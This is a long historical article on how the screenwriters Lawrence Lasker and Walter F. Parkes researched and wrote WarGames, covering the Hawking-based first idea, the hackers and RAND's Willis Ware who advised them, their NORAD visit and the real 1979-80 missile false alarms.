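# How Walter F. Parkes and Lawrence Lasker researched and wrote WarGames

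## The first idea and the scientist modelled on Stephen Hawking

*WarGames* is an American thriller about a teenager who comes close to starting a nuclear war from his bedroom. John Badham directed it from a screenplay by Lawrence Lasker and Walter F. Parkes, and it opened in the United States on 3 June 1983. It took about $80 million in the United States and Canada, and its writers were nominated for an Academy Award. Lasker and Parkes had begun in 1979 with a story that involved no computers or war. They kept two of its characters, a boy too bright for his surroundings and an older scientist.

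In the film the boy is David Lightman, a clever and idle Seattle schoolboy with a home computer and a modem, a device that lets computers exchange data over a telephone line. Hoping to play a company's unreleased games, he has the computer dial numbers in Sunnyvale, California, and reaches an unidentified system that lists some games. Two friends tell him that programmers often leave themselves a secret way in. David looks up the name attached to one of the games, Stephen Falken, and guesses that the password is Joshua, the name of Falken's dead son. He then starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The system is WOPR (War Operation Plan Response), a computer at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attack by aircraft and missiles. The military gave it control of the American missiles because too many officers had refused to launch in a drill. WOPR cannot tell a simulation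 from a war, and the game continues after David disconnects. The FBI arrests him, but he escapes and finds Falken living under another name on an island off Oregon. David and his classmate Jennifer Mack talk Falken into returning to NORAD, where the three persuade the military to hold back its counterattack. David then sets the computer to play tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It applies the lesson to nuclear war and gives up control of the missiles.

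### The writers and the evidence

Lasker and Parkes had roomed together at Yale. Parkes came to screenwriting from documentaries, and had received an Oscar nomination for *The California Reich* (1975), a film he co-made about neo-Nazis in California. Lasker, the son of the actress Jane Greer and the businessman and film producer Edward Lasker, had some background in journalism and in 1979 was reading scripts for the studio Orion. Neither man knew much about physics or the military, but both were used to learning about a subject by asking people. Parkes also drew on his documentary work for a detail in the film. David's father butters his corn by wrapping a slice of buttered bread round the cob, which, according to Mental Floss' *15 Surprising Facts About WarGames*, Parkes had seen an army staff sergeant do while he was shooting *The California Reich*.

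Nearly everything known about how the two men worked comes from recollections, most of them recorded long after the film's release. Badham, Lasker and Parkes recorded an audio commentary for a 1998 DVD, fifteen years after the release. The 2008 anniversary disc kept the commentary and added a 44-minute documentary, "Loading WarGames". DVD Talk's *WarGames* review lists the documentary's new interviews with both writers, Badham, the executive producer Leonard Goldberg and members of the cast and crew, and praises their frankness. Also in 2008, WIRED published an oral history by Scott Brown, and many later articles take their best quotations from it. Mental Floss's article for the film's 35th anniversary quotes WIRED and lists the commentary and the documentary as further resources, so its agreement with them doesn't independently confirm what they say.

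Lasker has also given new interviews. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* is undated, but one speaker mentions the coronavirus as current news, which suggests 2020 or soon after. In 2023 both writers appeared on the science podcast StarTalk, in the episode *How Storytelling Prevented Nuclear War*. By then Lasker had been telling the story of the first idea for years in much the same words, so the retellings add little support for it, and the differences between them are more useful.

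### The Genius

Lasker had the first idea after seeing a television documentary that featured Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge physicist, who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles. Hawking was trying to find one theory that would cover both gravity and the quantum behaviour of matter. Lasker thought Hawking might succeed and be unable to tell anybody. "So there was this idea that he'd need a successor," he told WIRED. He imagined the successor as a juvenile delinquent whose real trouble was that nobody had noticed how clever he was. Parkes and Lasker called the story *The Genius*, a title that fits either character.

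Lasker had not exaggerated the predicament by much. White (2002) recounts in *Stephen Hawking* that on an American lecture tour in 1976, even scientists who knew Hawking from conferences could barely understand his speech, and close colleagues translated for the people sitting near them. In a 1979 television interview, which the British Film Institute has put online as *Stephen Hawking on Black Holes*, a colleague relays his explanation to the viewer. The theory also seemed close. White reports that in his inaugural lecture as Lucasian Professor at Cambridge, Hawking suggested that physicists could have it by the end of the century.

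Lasker added the isolation. The real Hawking had a circle of people who understood him, and from the mid-1970s one of them usually lived in his house, a research student or young colleague who helped with his care in return for a room. Don Page, an American physicist who held the post for three years, walked with him to and from the department and had to learn to follow the mathematics in his head. White remarks, a little drily, that some of the genius was bound to rub off, at least in theory. The delinquent in *The Genius* is in roughly the same position as these helpers. Lasker never suggests in these interviews that he knew of the arrangement, and he may have arrived at the idea from the same facts.

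Parkes had his own idea for a boy character, though the accounts differ on it. In the WIRED version, Lasker already has both characters when he goes to Parkes, and the idea "resonated". In MEL Magazine, Lasker says that Parkes was himself toying with the idea of a smart delinquent. On StarTalk, Parkes remembers a book about a middle-class family, in Kansas he thinks, whose child turned out to be a prodigy, and about how hard it was to grow up with such a mind. That version involves no crime. The contradiction is slight, and David Lightman in the finished film has something of both boys. He comes from an ordinary, comfortable home and has a habit of breaking into the school's computer to change his grades.

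David Scott Lewis, a student and hacker in Los Angeles, also remembers the story at this stage. The writers met him during their research and partly modelled David on him. He told Fisher in *Q&A* that their original idea was about a boy who wins a science fair and becomes Hawking's protégé, and that it "had nothing to do with" hacking. Lewis has some stake in this contrast, since he goes on to say that the story changed direction when the writers met him. But he confirms that they described the early project to other people as a story about Hawking and an heir. The science fair is Lewis's detail, and it is hard to reconcile with Lasker's description of the boy as a delinquent. Either the writers left out the delinquency in the version Lewis remembers, or one of the two men has misremembered the character.

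The dates are roughly consistent. Lewis puts the meeting in 1978 or 1979. According to Mental Floss, the research began in 1979 with Goldberg's approval. In an interview described in CinemaBlend's *I Just Found Out A Key Character In WarGames Was Almost Played*, Parkes dates the initial script to 1980. All three dates would fit if Parkes and Lasker spent a year on research before they had a script.

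### The programme Lasker saw

In the 2008 account, Lasker remembered a documentary special in which the British actor Peter Ustinov introduced several geniuses, including Hawking. In the later interviews, he says he saw a documentary about Hawking but doesn't mention Ustinov.

The closest match featuring Ustinov is *Einstein's Universe*, a two-hour film for the centenary of Einstein's birth. The date is right, as it was first broadcast on 14 March 1979. Ustinov narrates, and scientists take him through relativity at an observatory in Texas. But the distributor's description, Corinth Films' *Einstein's Universe*, names seven of these scientists, including Roger Penrose and John Wheeler, and doesn't mention Hawking. The film is also about Einstein's physics rather than a range of geniuses.

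*The Key to the Universe*, which the BBC broadcast in January 1977, fits Lasker's description of Hawking much better. It dealt at length with Hawking's attempt to join general relativity to quantum mechanics, and White says it first showed the general public both this work and the facts of his disability. That combination almost exactly matches the dilemma Lasker described. But White does not mention Ustinov or the other geniuses in his account of the programme. The science writer Nigel Calder was behind both programmes, and Lasker may have seen both and later remembered them as one, but this is a guess. He may equally have seen a third programme that matches his memory in every detail. The Ustinov special remains unidentified for now.

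### Lennon and the wheelchair

The scientist was named Stephen Falken, which keeps Hawking's first name and replaces the hawk in his surname with a falcon. Parkes told WIRED that the writers always pictured him as John Lennon, who seemed to them a "spiritual cousin" of Hawking. Parkes says much the same in the behind-the-scenes feature that CinemaBlend describes, where Falken is loosely Hawking with Lennon's features. There is little reason to doubt this, since it concerns what the two writers imagined and they agree.

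Lasker goes further, saying that they communicated with Lennon through David Geffen, the record executive whose new label released Lennon's album *Double Fantasy* in November 1980, and that Lennon "was interested in the role". Geffen was a plausible intermediary, but the rest of the story depends on Lasker's word. He does not say whether Lennon received a script, an outline or a message, or what exactly he said in reply, and "interested" could mean anything from politeness to a firm intention. None of these accounts includes testimony from Lennon's side. The music site Ultimate Classic Rock looked at whether Lennon would have wanted the part and found a 2013 remark by Yoko Ono that the computer age would have excited him. She was talking about computers in general, and the site concedes that nobody can say for certain whether he would have taken an interest in the film.

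Lasker remembers the end of the plan in detail. He was writing the scene in which the audience first meets Falken, and describing Lennon's face from the cover of the November 1980 *Esquire*, when a friend telephoned. "You're gonna have to find a new Falken," the friend said. Mark David Chapman had shot Lennon dead in New York on 8 December. The anecdote has the polish of one that Lasker has told often, but he drops a useful fact in passing: Falken "was an astrophysicist in our second draft". So more than a year after the research began, and after the writers had heard about hackers and military computers, the scientist was still Hawking by profession. (The numbering of drafts is no help in dating anything. Mental Floss also gives the name "second draft" to a script that the pair turned in much later, while the film had its first director.)

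Falken also had Hawking's motorised wheelchair, which stayed in the script after Lennon's death. The first director, Martin Brest, whom the studio replaced with Badham soon after shooting began, removed it. According to Mental Floss, Brest thought that a famous scientist in a motorised wheelchair in a war room would remind audiences of *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 satire, which has a sinister adviser in a wheelchair in the same setting. His objection shows that the script had by then changed from *The Genius* into a film about nuclear command, while Falken had kept his illness.

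Ultimate Classic Rock says instead that Parkes wanted Hawking himself to play Falken, that the producers refused because of *Dr. Strangelove*, and that Lennon was the next choice. If the objection was Brest's, that order cannot be right, because Lennon died while the writers were still working on the script, and Brest joined only after they had finished it and Goldberg had taken it round the studios. The site also reverses the film's alert scale, treating DEFCON 1 as the calm end. Most likely, retellings turned Hawking from a model for the character into a candidate for the part. In the interviews quoted here, neither writer mentions approaching Hawking or wanting him to act.

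The role went to John Wood, an English stage and screen actor, who plays Falken on his feet.

### The two Falkens

Dropping the wheelchair also removed the disease, and with it Falken's original reason for needing the boy. The film gives him a different history. We Are the Mutants' *Falken's Maze* (2016) describes a man who became a recluse after losing his young son, and who is both horrified by what others used his work to justify and resigned to it. In the film, he is also the designer of the military's computer. Neither writer says, when discussing Hawking and Lennon, when the dead son was added to the script or whose idea he was.

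The change reverses the plot. Lasker first planned to work out how a boy could get into trouble and "get discovered by a brainy scientist", but in the film the boy discovers the scientist. Falken has let the world believe that he is dead, and David has to find him twice, first in a library while looking for a password, and then in person on the island. *WarGames* also replaces the deadline in *The Genius*, the progress of one man's illness, with a countdown that threatens everybody.

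This second Falken also has no discovery to hand on, only a conclusion, which he explains to David and Jennifer at some length. He built Joshua, the program that runs on WOPR, so that computers could learn from mistakes too dangerous for people to make. But he never managed to teach it futility, the knowledge that there is a time to give up. His example is tic-tac-toe, which no one can win once both players know the game, and he complains that the men in the war room still believe they can win a nuclear war. He shows his visitors a film about dinosaurs and says that nature will start again after people, probably with the bees. He has chosen to live three miles from a primary target so that he will die at once. He has no use for a successor, since he expects nobody to be left. The first Falken needed someone to listen to him, whereas the teenagers have to persuade this one to go back.

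Lewis, who knew the earlier idea, doubts that much of it survived. He told Fisher that Falken is still based on Hawking, but that the writers had first imagined a much closer relationship between Falken and David. He said he does not really see a protégé in the film, beyond a suggestion that David might one day take over. He is clearly right about how little time the two spend together, since Falken does not appear in person until the last third of the film, when the plot is mainly about the missiles.

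The ending keeps part of the mentor story. Falken could never teach Joshua the lesson of futility, and David finishes that work. While the officers shout at David to shut the program down or try to win, Falken encourages him to let the machine play itself, and it learns futility from tic-tac-toe in a few minutes. David is Falken's heir in a sense, since he understands what the older man was trying to do and carries it through, as the delinquent was meant to do in *The Genius*, except that the knowledge goes to a computer. The casting strengthens the connection. Badham considered giving Joshua, who has the name of Falken's dead son, a child's voice to recall the boy. He then asked Wood, who played Falken, to record the part, reading each line backwards so that every word would come out flat. Joshua and David share the role of successor, which the delinquent had alone in the earlier story.

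The writers still describe the film in terms of its first version. On StarTalk, Parkes called it a "character premise" about a kid who needed a mentor and a genius who needed someone to receive his knowledge, and said that the nuclear war and the computers came out of research. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave the pair an award in 2023. Its *Future Of Life Award 2023* (2023) quotes Parkes describing the mentor as a "self-exiled scientist in need of a successor". The exile comes from the finished film and the need for a successor comes from *The Genius*, but no single version of Falken in the surviving accounts has both.

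## What futurists, a RAND engineer and hackers told the writers

Lasker told WIRED that in 1979 he and Parkes were "complete newbies" who didn't know that a home computer could connect to another one. They learned what they needed for *WarGames* by taking *The Genius* to people who knew about computers. Several of those people now remember the story's change of subject as their own doing.

### Games, war games and the telephone

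The futurist Peter Schwartz worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in California, from 1972 to 1981. When the writers brought him *The Genius*, he told them about a new subculture of extremely bright young people, soon to be known as hackers. They played computer games about war in space or blowing up the world, while SRI was running computerised war games for the military. A boy looking for something to play could plausibly come across a game that the military was using, though Schwartz doesn't claim to have offered this as a plot.

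The overlap was older than SRI's war games. In 1962, a group of hackers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote Spacewar, in which two players fire torpedoes at each other's rockets while a star's gravity pulls at both. Mandel (2021), in *Is this a game, or is it real?*, explains that throughout the 1960s people could play it only in research institutions, because nobody else had a computer. We Are the Mutants points out that defence money paid for much of the computing in such places, including SRI. Schwartz gives Global Thermonuclear War as an example of what people were playing, but this detail may owe something to *WarGames*, where the game has the same title.

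Parkes seems to credit Schwartz when he says that before "our conversation" Falken was just a way into the adult side of the film, which "wasn't even much about computers yet".

The writers still needed a way for the boy in Schwartz's idea to reach a military computer. Keith Critchlow, Parkes's partner on *The California Reich*, told them that computers were connected over telephone lines. "We had no idea, and that's what made it click," Lasker told MEL Magazine. The plot depends on this connection, because David uses a modem in his Seattle bedroom to reach a machine without knowing whose it is. This account comes only from Lasker's recollection, and the WIRED history doesn't mention Critchlow.

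### Uncle Ollie

The writers tried several military plots before settling on one. In a version Parkes described to WIRED, the boy talks by computer with someone he knows as Uncle Ollie, who turns out to be OLI, the Omnipresent Laser Interceptor, a defensive space laser run by an intelligent program. This version probably dates from after Critchlow's news, because the boy already has a computer link. The older friend and the weapon are one character, which the finished film splits into Falken and WOPR.

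Parkes remembers doing a good deal of research into lasers in space and on the ground. "We could never make it work," he said, and he found the idea too speculative and less specific than the one they chose. His judgment is plausible, since SRI ran war games on computers but nobody could show the writers an intelligent laser in orbit.

David Scott Lewis, the Los Angeles hacker, told Fisher that the space weapons were his idea, and that the writers scrapped them and made him the character instead. Parkes doesn't say where the idea came from. Lewis told MEL Magazine only that he had hoped for a story about a space-based shield, and he placed the meeting around the time of "the whole Reagan/Star Wars thing". If he meant Reagan's speech calling for lasers to shoot down Soviet missiles, that date can't be right, because Reagan gave the speech in March 1983, less than three months before the film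 opened.

### The hackers

Lewis met the writers through a friend who was a secretary at the William Morris agency. He was then at college and, Lasker says, belonged to the computer club at UCLA. His interest had begun with a *60 Minutes* segment called "Dial E for Embezzlement", and he wrote to the programme for a transcript to study. He took Lasker to a computer users' meeting in Santa Ana and showed Parkes how to hack, which he thinks was the first real hacking either writer saw. He still won't say what he broke into. Afterwards they could phone him with questions, even in the middle of the night.

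He has described his own hacking differently in different interviews. He told WIRED that he "just wanted to see what I could get away with", while in MEL Magazine he says he was testing security on contract, for people who knew what he was doing. Both could be true of different occasions, but only the first account resembles David.

John Draper was already famous as a phone phreak, someone who explored the telephone network and got free calls out of it. He took the name Captain Crunch from the cereal whose toy whistle he had used to open a trunk line. He told the writers how to find computers by dialling one number after another until a modem answered, which he called scanning. The name wardialing came later, from the film. Draper says the writers got the technique from him, but Lewis used it too, and Kevin Mitnick, another early hacker, told WIRED that it was common. Kaplan (2016) writes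 in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* that the writers heard about it from "a hacker friend" as "demon-dialing". The friend could be Lewis, who remained friends with Lasker, or somebody else.

### Willis Ware

The writers had a boy who could find computers by telephone, but they doubted that the military would leave one of its computers reachable that way. Lasker lived a few blocks from RAND, the research institute in Santa Monica that has long worked for the US military. According to Kaplan, Lasker called RAND's public affairs office in 1980 and was soon talking to Willis Ware, who invited both writers to his office. Lasker told MEL Magazine that he spent a lot of time in RAND's library and eventually met Ware. Both accounts may well be true, since Lewis remembers that anyone could walk into RAND then.

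Ware was an electrical engineer who worked on John von Neumann's pioneering computer at Princeton, joined RAND in 1952 to help build a copy, and later ran its computer science department. In April 1967 he chaired a conference session in Atlantic City on how computers might leak information. His paper for the session, *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967), deals with computers that many people share from remote terminals, connected through communication lines and a switching centre. Such a computer holds several people's programs at once, along with files of differing sensitivity, so one user's information can reach another by accident or through a deliberate attempt to get it.

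Ware describes how each part of the system can fail or be attacked. A circuit that keeps programs apart may fail. A spy may tap a line or pick up radiation from the equipment, and the switching centre may connect the wrong user. An operator may replace the supervising program with a rigged one. Because users are at a distance, the computer must identify each one and then check separately which files that person may see. Ware also thinks it may be unwise to use a password repeatedly, since others can easily find it out. Near the end he asks how a business can know that its supplier hasn't built in "ins" that only the supplier knows about, which is close to what Falken leaves in WOPR. Neither Parkes nor Lasker mentions having read the paper.

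The second half of Ware's paper compares military systems with commercial ones. Most of the technical precautions are the same, but Ware sees an important difference in the users. People who handle classified information are under a single authority, so a designer can rely on their discipline as part of the protection. A man who receives a secret on his terminal by mistake is expected to report it, just as he would hand in a document he found in a hallway.

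Ware was less trusting when he answered the writers some thirteen years later. According to Lasker, he called NORAD's claim to have no contact with the outside world "a load of malarkey", because people left a way in so that they could work from home at the weekend. Kaplan's version is much the same. In it, officers left a port open, and anybody who dialled the right number could get in. In both versions, the security hole is made by users whom the 1967 paper had treated as disciplined. Ware died in 2013, and Kaplan doesn't say whether he heard the story from Ware or from the writers.

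Ware was saying similar things in public. In *Security and Privacy in the 80s*, a talk he gave in Phoenix in April 1980, he said there was "absolutely no question" that computer-based record systems were vulnerable. He explained that in the early 1970s computer security had mostly meant locks, fire precautions and checks on staff, while the hard part, software to control access, had received little attention. He may also have felt freer to talk about military computers than before. In a 2000 message, he recalled that *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, a report by a Pentagon committee he had chaired in the late 1960s, stayed classified for nine years until RAND republished it in 1979.

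Kaplan gives another reason to take Ware's word, saying that Ware had "helped design the software for the real NORAD computer". The lawyer Kevin Bankston says much the same in MEL Magazine, possibly following Kaplan, whose book the article quotes. Ware's own recollections do not support this. In an interview by David Walden, *Willis H. Ware* (2011), he goes through his career job by job and mentions neither NORAD nor *WarGames*. He describes himself and his colleagues as informal advisers who helped the Air Force install systems and improve its software. The one command system he discusses belonged to the Strategic Air Command, whose project officer complained that he and the contractors might as well have been speaking different languages. RAND responded by giving the senior officers a three-day course on what a computer was. The chapter headings of Ware's memoir, *RAND and the Information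 Evolution* (2008), do not mention NORAD or the film either, although that is weak evidence.

Kaplan's claim may exaggerate something true. Ware told Walden that he spent some of his time getting the System Development Corporation running. This RAND offshoot wrote the programs for SAGE, a network of computers that tracked enemy bombers. The Computer History Museum (2017) lists RAND among the contractors that completed SAGE, and a group of SAGE sectors made up a NORAD division, according to an Air Force film quoted in the *SAGE Talk Transcript*. So Ware helped to set up an organisation that wrote software for NORAD's air defences. That is not the same as designing the software himself, and SAGE was not the missile-warning system the writers were asking about.

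According to the interview, one of RAND's computers served a dozen users at a time in the 1960s, and some of them dialled in from Air Force installations. Ware had therefore known for years that military people reached distant computers by telephone, which was a better qualification for the advice he gave. However, these calls went from the bases to RAND, not the other way.

The best-known support for Ware came after the film opened. President Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting on arms talks, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. According to Kaplan, Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Vessey had put the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official. Latham knew that the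 National Security Agency (NSA) had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese communications systems, and reasoned that others could one day do the same to American ones. His answer supports Ware on the vulnerability of military computers in general, but it concerns what a foreign intelligence service might manage and does not show that anybody could enter NORAD's warning system by telephone. It is also not a fully independent opinion, since Latham and Ware were old friends and Ware had served on the NSA's scientific advisory board.

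### The break-in

David's route into WOPR uses nearly all of this advice, starting with the dialling of numbers in Sunnyvale. According to Kaplan, the real program let each number ring twice before going on to the next, and recorded any number at which a modem answered with its squawk. This took more patience than skill, because an American telephone exchange code covers 10,000 numbers, and at twenty seconds a call the computer would need more than two days to dial them all.

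David assumes the unidentified machine belongs to the games company because that is what he was looking for. Its list of games includes chess as well as Global Thermonuclear War, and on a screen a military simulation looks much like a game a company might sell. Schwartz's advice makes the mistake believable, and Ware's explains why a military computer might be reachable by telephone.

David's friends Malvin and Jim next tell him about the back door. None of the advisers claims to have suggested this idea. It may have come from Ware, who had described something like it in 1967, but it could equally have come from a hacker.

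David's only clue to the password is a game called Falken's Maze. He searches books, magazines, films and microfiche in several libraries and finds "Poker and Armageddon", an article on bluffing in a nuclear standoff that Falken wrote with John McKittrick, the official now in charge of WOPR. Lewis told WIRED that the search for the password was "clearly a reference to many of my antics", and he told Fisher that the library was really the research library at UCLA. The password, Joshua, still works years after Falken's supposed death, which illustrates Ware's doubts about permanent passwords.

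After that the film goes well beyond what the advisers had told the writers. Draper, who also helped on the set, accepted that a hacker could find a games company by scanning, but he thought WOPR was "a stupid, crazy thing". The open port Ware described might let a stranger into a computer that officers used for weekend work. In the film, that computer also runs the war games, feeds the screens in the war room and controls the missiles. No adviser is on record as saying that one machine did all this. The closest thing in the writers' research was what they heard at NORAD about false alarms.

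Lewis gave the writers the idea for the last scene, in which David types a zero and the computer plays against itself. Lasker remembers asking him on the telephone whether a computer could play games with itself. "Yes! Number of players: zero," Lewis replied. Mental Floss credits the idea to the hackers generally, but there is no reason to prefer that account to Lasker's more specific memory.

### Who turned the story towards computers

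WIRED credits Schwartz with starting the change from *The Genius* to *WarGames*. Lasker credits Critchlow, at least for the moment when the plot came together. Lewis dates the change from his own meeting with the writers. He and Schwartz both remember hearing the Hawking story first, which is possible if the writers kept describing the project in its old form for a while.

The dates are too imprecise to settle the question. The earlier of Lewis's two dates, 1978, would place him before the date usually given for the project's start. We Are the Mutants says the writers approached Schwartz in 1979, and Lasker says most of the research happened that year. Kaplan puts the meeting with Ware in 1980.

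What the writers needed to know at each stage is a better guide to the order of these conversations. They could not have asked Ware whether the military closed its computers to telephone lines before learning that computers used them. They must therefore have spoken to Critchlow before Ware, even though Lasker mentions Critchlow last. They probably spoke to Critchlow before Lewis too, because after a demonstration of hacking by modem they would already have known what Critchlow told them. Schwartz's advice required no knowledge of telephones, and Parkes's remark suggests that it came early. If so, Lewis did not bring computers into the story, but he may well have made hacking the centre of it.

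Lewis's claim to have inspired David Lightman is also partly right. He told Fisher that the character was based on him "more than anyone else by far", and MEL Magazine that it was "mostly me". Lasker told WIRED that Lewis "wasn't exactly the inspiration. But he was a model", and later said that some of what David does comes from things Lewis had done. Lasker's version fits the history better, because the writers already had a clever, troublesome boy as a character before they met any hackers. They mainly took behaviour from Lewis: the library search, the answer about zero players and, he says, some lines of dialogue. Lewis also feels that the film captures his personality better than the screenplay did, since David was darker on the page. But the lighter David came from Badham and the actor Matthew Broderick, after the writers had finished drawing on Lewis.

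## The visit to NORAD and the NORAD of the film

Lasker and Parkes asked Willis Ware how a stranger might reach NORAD's computers by telephone, and they also visited NORAD's command post, which was under about 2,000 feet of rock at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. WIRED dates the visit to the summer of 1980 and says that the writers were looking for ideas for their war room. Lasker told MEL Magazine that most of the research happened in 1979, but the visit almost certainly took place in 1980, because the commander they met was General James Hartinger, who took over NORAD at the start of that year. A letter by Hartinger (1980) to the Air Force's chief of staff shows that he was in charge there early in the year.

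### Getting into the mountain

Lasker credits Duncan Wilmore, a lieutenant colonel who ran an Air Force public information office, with getting the two writers into NORAD. Lasker kept pestering him for a tour until Wilmore let them join one for VIPs. But Badham told Simon, in *John Badham's Tides of War*, that they got in "through the White House". SciFlicks' film trivia list, *WarGames The Facts*, claims that the producers never got into the command centre and had to imagine it.

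Lasker's account is the best supported. He was there, whereas Badham joined the film about two years later and was repeating what he had heard. Badham brings up the White House just after saying that Lasker's parents were friends of the Reagans, but Jimmy Carter was president in the summer of 1980. Badham may have confused the tour with the Camp David screening, which Lasker did arrange through the Reagans. He agrees with Lasker that VIPs could tour the mountain. What is known of Wilmore also fits Lasker's account. Military Times records that Wilmore retired from the Air Force as a lieutenant colonel in 1981, and he has a small part in the film as Major Lem.

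The trivia item may be a garbled version of something true, since the set designers may well have worked without seeing the real NORAD. It can't be true of the writers unless Lasker invented the whole visit. In the film, David escapes from NORAD by slipping into a group of tourists. The writers had also entered with a tour group, though neither says the idea came from their visit.

### A drink with the commander

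As the writers walked back to their bus, Hartinger came up behind them, put a hand on each of them and said he understood they were writing a movie about him. He suggested a drink. When Parkes said they had to get back to their hotel, Hartinger asked whether a man with 50,000 people under his command couldn't get them there.

Lasker has given two versions of the rest. In the WIRED version, the writers summed up their script as "machines are taking over", and Hartinger agreed heartily, saying "I sleep well at night knowing I'm in charge." In the MEL Magazine version, Hartinger also said that the Defense Department was always trying to make him speed things up and "get humans out of the loop", and that there had been some false alarms.

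The loop is the chain of steps between a sensor's reading and a decision. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the false alarms, describes how it worked. When a satellite or radar picked up something that might be a missile, duty officers at four command posts conferred, and NORAD's commander judged whether North America was under threat. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less. Automating the assessment would have saved some of that time but removed the person who could say that the computer was wrong. Hartinger, who had no missiles to launch, was defending his own role in judging the warning.

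The opening of *WarGames* is about whether missile officers would obey an order to fire. Two men in a missile silo receive what looks like a genuine order. The senior officer won't turn his key without first speaking to somebody on the telephone, even when his junior points a pistol at him. The order turns out to be a drill, which 22 per cent of the missile commanders have failed. McKittrick, the official in charge of WOPR, proposes to take "the men out of the loop". General Beringer, NORAD's commander in the film, objects that he sleeps pretty well knowing the men are down there, but McKittrick gets his way and WOPR is given control of the missiles.

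The scene contains both phrases that Lasker remembers Hartinger using at the bar. Either the writers borrowed them from Hartinger, or Lasker now attributes lines from the script to him by mistake. Neither writer says that the conversation prompted the scene. In both versions Hartinger is responding to a message the writers already had, so the broad theme, at least, did not come from him.

The film treats McKittrick's worry as a serious one. A threat to retaliate is weaker if a fifth of the crews won't carry it out, and nobody watching the drill can tell whether the officer who hesitates is being wise or failing at his job. The last act supports the officer, because when WOPR tries to launch the missiles itself, no one is left in the silos to refuse.

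Lasker says that he and Parkes based Beringer on Hartinger. Hartinger's clearest contribution to the character is a commander's distrust of machines that would do his job. Badham had his own father in mind, who had been a brigadier general in the Air Force. Mental Floss quotes Badham as saying that Barry Corbin, whom he cast in the part, reminded him of his father "in so many ways". Badham also admitted to Simon that the character has echoes of *Dr. Strangelove*. Corbin improvised Beringer's best-known line, an offer to urinate on a spark plug if it would help, and said it came from something that happened to a cousin.

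### The attack on the screens

If Hartinger mentioned false alarms in the summer of 1980, he had recent examples to draw on. NORAD's computers had sent out false warnings of an attack twice that June, and a more alarming case the previous November had taken up much of his first months in command.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack intended for a test appeared on the live warning display at Cheyenne Mountain, showing more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president. Within about a minute, officers had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. The defense secretary, Harold Brown, explained the incident to President Carter in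 a memo that a White House aide, William Odom, forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown says the conference dismissed the attack in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from when the test data appeared.

Meanwhile, NORAD launched ten fighters. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter in a secret memo that no American nuclear forces had raised their alert. The memo is better evidence because it dates from within two weeks of the event.

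Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because NORAD was testing the simulation on its own computers when the data somehow crossed into the live display. Hartinger wrote in his letter that his investigators could not reproduce the failure after four months of tests, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had asked for a separate computer for such tests but that the request had failed for lack of funds. NORAD got a separate test facility in September 1980.

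In June 1980 the false attacks appeared on screens at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, and at the Pentagon, but not at NORAD. According to Brown's next memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's display showed two incoming missiles and then 200 early on 3 June. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first warning, the display showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's display then showed 200, and soon 220 more that had supposedly already landed. Officers at the Pentagon held one conference and then a more senior one, which caused the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. NORAD confirmed that no sensor had detected anything, and SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first warning.

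Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer still called the more senior conference, which put an aircraft in the air. The senators say the officer called it to make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

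NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, which recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's crews started their engines again, but this time the Pentagon didn't call the senior conference. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in a machine that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD couldn't see what it was sending, so it later installed a display that showed the outgoing messages. It also changed the format of the test messages, and SAC told its duty officer to check NORAD's warnings against the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

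Even this explanation was uncertain, because Brown told Carter that NORAD couldn't get the suspected chip to fail again. In November Brown had said that the system was fundamentally sound, but he now wrote that the false alarms "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". He wanted to make repairs "with a minimum of publicity".

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because the people in the system had corrected the machines' errors. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same errors could have been far more dangerous during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles at the time. *WarGames* makes a similar change to the circumstances. WOPR shows the officers a consistent attack, with bombers and submarines as well as missiles, so they don't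 see the contradictions that exposed the real false alarms. They are saved because they wait to hear from the bases that WOPR shows as hit.

### Walter Cronkite and the simulation tape

In Lasker's account, as reported by Mental Floss, Parkes was discouraged one day and wondered whether anybody would believe that a boy trying to play a computer game could fool the whole American military. Lasker turned on the television and heard Walter Cronkite, the CBS newsreader, report one of these alarms. The United States had thought it was under attack because a simulation tape was still in a machine. Lasker turned off the television and told Parkes that they should keep working.

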